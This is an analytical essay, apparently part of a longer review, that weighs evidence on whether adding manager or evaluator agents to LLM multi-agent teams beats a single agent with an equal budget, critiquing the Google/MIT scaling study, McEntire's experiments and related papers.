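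For the chess game, such an evaluator could click on a bishop, try to move it like a rook, and see whether the program allows it, whereas ChatDev's reviewer could only judge the code by reading it. The evaluator would still have to think of trying the illegal move.

There is no test for whether a design is attractive, so Anthropic's developer broke the judgement into more concrete criteria that an agent could grade. This makes the grades easier to compare and gives the generator something specific to improve. A person might still disagree with the grades, and two agents with the same taste could both favour the same bland layout.

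The developer used a separate evaluator because agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, while a separate agent tuned to be sceptical gave feedback the generator could use. This fits the evidence that models are lenient with their own errors. But the evaluator differs from a self-check in at least four ways: it has a fresh context, a sceptical prompt, written criteria and access to the running application. An agent that had to test its own application in a browser against the same criteria might gain much of the same benefit. Comparing the two setups would show how much of the improvement requires a second agent.

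Whether a checking agent helps may also depend on the model it checks. AI Engineer (2026), reporting on a talk about this system by two Anthropic employees, says that the harness, the software around the model, has to change as models improve. A better generator may make so few ordinary mistakes that a routine check only adds delay. It may also make subtler mistakes that the old evaluator can't detect, as GPT-4o did with the HumanEval tests. Iyengar therefore recommends remeasuring a verifier's acceptance rates whenever the model it checks changes.

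## Whether adding a manager agent beats a single agent

A manager or verifier can improve a team and still be a poor use of the budget. Assigning work, reading reports and asking for corrections all use tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. A single agent could have used those tokens on the task, for instance to test its chess program with more illegal moves. The fourth premise holds only if supervision achieves more than that extra work would.

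### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair test gives the single agent the same model, tools, prompts and number of tokens as the team. Otherwise the team may win for reasons unrelated to its manager. For example, a team that can run its chess program ten times will probably beat an agent that can run it once, but the agent might do just as well with ten runs.

The single agent and the team also need the same information for a fair comparison. Building on a result by Ao and colleagues, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that if two designs differ in both how they organise the agents and what information reaches the final decision, one can't tell from their scores which difference mattered. In the TeamBench runs, for example, a single agent with the full requirements came within five percentage points of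 the team.

Tokens are harder to equalise because a team needs some of them to communicate. Researchers can fix the total, which leaves the team fewer for the task, or let each design use what it needs and report how many it used alongside its score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov took the second approach. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, without web search, using five ways of coordinating agents. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two designs, so 100 questions were too few to rank them.

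They also cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) similarly conclude from 27 papers on agents that coordination overhead frequently cancels the benefits of collaboration. However, only two of those papers were mainly about coordination, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

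### One agent against four kinds of team

Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they published in December 2025 and have since revised. As Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* pointed out, the study had not yet gone through peer review. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements:

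- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a manager directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a manager directs the workers, who can also send each other some messages.

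The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools. The average success rates of the single agent and the manager-led team were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With a manager | Relative change | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Decentralized, +74.5% |
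| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | About 32% | +0.2% | Decentralized, +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | Decentralized, +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in a game) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

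The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the manager-led team's 80.8% gain in finance is a gain of 28 percentage points. In PlanCraft, the manager-led team did much worse than the single agent. Every kind of team lost at least 39% there, and the independent agents lost the most, at 70.0%. Across the five benchmarks other than finance, adding a manager lowered scores by about 15% on average.

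Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per model. The scores for individual models imply that the manager-led team solved three fewer tasks than the single agent in 180 attempts on SWE-bench, and 12 fewer on Terminal-Bench.

The budgets may also have been unequal, although the researchers report matching them at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the manager-led team 27.7. Their success rates were almost the same, but the team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The 4,800 figure may exclude messages between agents. According to the appendix, the single agent could take at most ten turns, while the manager's three workers could take up to 45 between them.

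If the team used more computation than the single agent, its losses are stronger evidence against it, and part of its gain in finance could come from the extra computation rather than the manager.

The independent team is also a weak baseline. A common way to spend a larger budget without a manager is to make several attempts and either take a majority vote or keep the attempt that passes a test. The researchers tested neither method, so the results don't show whether a manager beats these cheaper methods.

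### Why finance and crafting differed

PlanCraft uses the game Minecraft, in which players make objects from materials. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the right pattern and crafted the wall. The manager-led team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe took a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed a worker.

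Dividing the work was more useful in finance. Asked about a merger, a single agent searched the news, skimmed company filings and then followed one lead after another without covering enough ground. The team's manager gave three workers parts that each could start without the others' answers: news and regulation, the filings, and the effect on the business. It then combined their results.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how easily each task divides into parts. This is plausible, but they did not measure divisibility separately. Their score for task complexity is almost the same for finance (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), and it partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark.

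The finance gain may also come more from the plan than from the additional agents. The manager made sure that the agents looked into all three subjects, but a single agent could do the same if its prompt told it to cover them before answering. The study kept prompts the same and didn't test this. In the MathChat experiment, a clearer prompt worked at least as well as an additional agent, so a single agent with a clearer prompt would be a sensible comparison here too.

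### What the error figures measure

The 17.2-fold growth in errors for independent teams, against 4.4-fold for teams with a manager, is easy to read as a statement about how often the teams failed. But the researchers define two kinds of error amplification. The task-level kind compares failure rates:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks the single agent fails

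The 17.2 and 4.4 instead measure how much extra work coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the traces. On this measure, a single agent scores 1.0, decentralized teams 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The researchers describe the measure in words but give no formula, so others would have trouble reproducing it.

The single agent and the teams differ far less in the task-level figures than in the trace-level ones. The success rates reported alongside the trace-level figures match the average of the study's first four benchmarks, before the researchers added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On those four, the manager-led team failed almost exactly as often as the single agent (54% of tasks versus 53%), while the independent team failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate.

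The largest trace-level figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers recorded no coordination failures for the independent teams, yet these teams scored highest on a measure of the work such failures cause.

Still, the figures help explain how a manager can contain errors without making the team better than one agent. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 compare two kinds of team. Splitting up the work creates opportunities for error that a single agent doesn't have, and a manager that compares the workers' results can catch some of those errors.

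The manager-led team made fewer errors of some kinds than the single agent. Its agents failed to use a fact established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the single agent, and they contradicted themselves less often. These improvements required a great deal of communication. On a task such as PlanCraft, an agent can be consistent and still run out of turns before it crafts the required item.

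The researchers also tested whether trace-level error amplification helped predict success after accounting for other differences between the teams. It didn't (p = 0.658). But they gave each arrangement the same amplification value on every benchmark, so the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of amplification from that of the arrangement's other features.

### The 45% threshold

The researchers conclude that additional agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Leaving out its other terms, the effect of adding agents is

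0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate)

with the success rate measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

One reason to expect this pattern is that a more accurate agent leaves a team fewer results to repair and more to spoil. If one agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, a team can repair at most 20 results and could spoil 80. If the agent gets only 20 right, those numbers are reversed.

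The results on SWE-bench Verified all fit the 45% threshold. The three models that scored below it alone did better with a manager, and the six that scored above it did worse. GPT-5-nano rose from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. On Terminal-Bench, a manager did not always help models that scored below 45% alone. Of the six such models, two improved, two stayed the same and two got worse. The three models above 45% all got worse.

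Chance could produce part of this pattern. A model that was unlucky when working alone on its 20 tasks would look weak and then seem to improve with a team, while a lucky one would seem to get worse.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. The threshold comes from the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which had a p-value of 0.004 in the simplest analysis. The p-value rose to 0.105 when they allowed for similarity among results from the same benchmark. They call the threshold their most robust finding, but the significant result they cite for it is a different one, which shows only that success rates are higher where a single agent also does well.

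The 45% figure is therefore more useful as a warning than as a rule. As models improve, single agents will pass the threshold on more of today's tasks, and adding a manager will help less on them. But people will also give better models harder tasks, where a single agent may again start with a low success rate.

### How well the results predict other cases

The formula in the revised version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A summary of the earlier version, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, gives an R² of 0.524. In the revised study, a much simpler formula that uses only the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little to the prediction.

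The researchers also report that the formula correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on the web-research benchmark with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three.

The manager-led team did well in this check:

| Model | Single agent | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
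| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The web-research benchmark has only 100 tasks, so the gains for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could easily be due to chance. Even so, these results favor managers more than those of the older models, which on average gained almost nothing on the same tasks. Managing well might require abilities that the older models lacked, but one benchmark is too little to show a trend. All three models are also now well behind the leading ones.

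The study also gives some evidence that a designer who can afford a better model for only some of the agents should give it to the workers. The researchers paired strong and weak models from the same company on the web-research tasks. Teams with a weak manager and strong workers scored slightly higher than teams with a strong manager and weak workers: 21% versus 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% versus 37% for Anthropic's, and 23% versus 18% for Google's.

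### An experiment with a perfect single agent

McEntire's *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* describes a smaller experiment that gave four designs the same software tasks and computing budget. A single agent completed all 28 tasks. A pipeline, in which work passes through a series of stages, completed none and spent its entire $50 budget on planning. According to CafeF's *Nghiên cứu mới*, a Vietnamese press report, a hierarchy in which one agent delegated to others failed 36% of the time, and a self-organising swarm failed 68% of the time.

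McEntire's article does not give the number of attempts for the hierarchy or the swarm. Their percentages are consistent with 10 and 19 failures in 28 attempts each, and if those were the counts, the single agent's lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unclear how varied the work was. McEntire writes of 28 tasks, but CafeF writes of 28 runs, which could be a few tasks repeated many times.

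The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. When one agent always succeeds, a team can't do better, so the experiment could only show whether a hierarchy spoils work that one agent can already do. The result is a good reason to avoid a manager on such tasks, but it doesn't show whether a manager would help on tasks that one agent usually fails. McEntire presents it as an argument against adding coordination too early, not against teams in general.

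The reviewers rejected 87% of submissions. He attributes this to information lost each time agents summarise their work for the next stage, not to bad work. But the reviewers may have been too strict, or much of the work may have been faulty. Running hidden tests on the rejected programs would have shown which.

The summary of McEntire's preprint, *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026), claims that coordination overhead rises from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with 15, whatever the model's capability. It gives the variation between models as 0.0000. Real token counts would almost certainly differ a little from model to model, so these figures may well come from a formula rather than observed runs.

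*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that losing information matters. Teams that imitated a pipeline, a hierarchy or a committee did worse than a single expert agent on the same tasks. Teams that shared a memory, known as a blackboard, were more than twice as efficient as the best of these imitations. Efficiency isn't the same as success, but the result suggests that a team's performance depends on how its agents share information as well as on their number.

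A possible reason is that company structures rely on a shared history and much unwritten knowledge, which agents don't have. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that this background lets human product managers, developers and testers work through brief messages. An agent with the title of product manager has only its prompt and the messages it receives.

### What developers report

Companies that build these systems have found uses for teams, though their accounts are not independent tests. Anthropic reports that agents can work together efficiently when they exchange clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. It sees a use for simple swarms on problems that divide into many independent parts, such as searching software for vulnerabilities, particularly if the agents can also specialise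 or learn from each other.

This experience suggests that agents work better with clear lines of authority than as a group of equals. It doesn't show that a manager with several workers would find more vulnerabilities than one agent with the same budget. A single agent could search one file after another, and the team's main advantage might be that it finishes sooner.

Three workers searching at the same time may return an answer in half an hour when one agent would need more than an hour. That speed can justify using a team even if it uses more tokens, so a fair comparison measures both time and tokens.

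Multi-agent systems can use a lot of tokens. Anthropic described a multi-agent research system in 2025, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* cites the company's report that agents used 15 times as many tokens. The citation doesn't include the baseline for that figure, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from having several agents. If a team did use 15 times as many tokens as a single agent, a fair comparison would give the single agent 15 attempts, or 15 times as many tokens for one attempt.

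### When a manager becomes a bottleneck

Under a fixed budget, whether a manager helps can depend on whether the task splits into independent parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent or team has 30 turns. The manager uses nine to assign the work, read the reports and combine them, which leaves seven for each of three workers. If the task consists of three separate searches that take six turns each, every worker can finish. If it consists of 12 one-turn steps that each depend on the one before, no worker can finish alone, so someone has to describe the half-finished work to the next worker. A single agent could complete all 12 steps with 18 turns to spare.

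Larger teams make this worse. The Google and MIT researchers fitted a curve to the average number of turns used by teams of different sizes:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with a measured 7.2 for a single agent. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. But their own test with up to nine agents doesn't show such a firm limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and returns for the manager-led team running on Gemini 2.5 Pro began to diminish only after five.

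Adding a manager is easier to justify when the work is too large for one agent's context. A single agent reviewing thousands of files will eventually lose track of what it read first, while several workers can each keep a smaller part in context. The comparison by the Google and MIT researchers provides little evidence about such cases, because its average of 4,800 reasoning tokens is a tiny fraction of what these models can hold. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file, even though all the files would have fit into one context.

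Dividing the work also hides conflicts from the manager. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) argues that subagents greatly speed up independent tasks, but that the manager can't detect conflicts that are hidden from it. It quotes a warning from Cognition, which makes a coding agent, that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

Suppose one worker on the chess program names squares by letter and number, such as e4, while another numbers them from 0 to 63. Each part can pass its own tests, and both workers can truthfully report that they have finished. A manager that reads only these reports won't detect the mismatch. It could set the format before assigning the work, but it would have to foresee this conflict and every other one. It could instead read all the code, but that would use up much of what it saved by delegating. A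 single agent is more likely to still have its earlier choice in its context when it writes the second part. The team would find the mismatch immediately if it ran the combined program and tried to move a piece.
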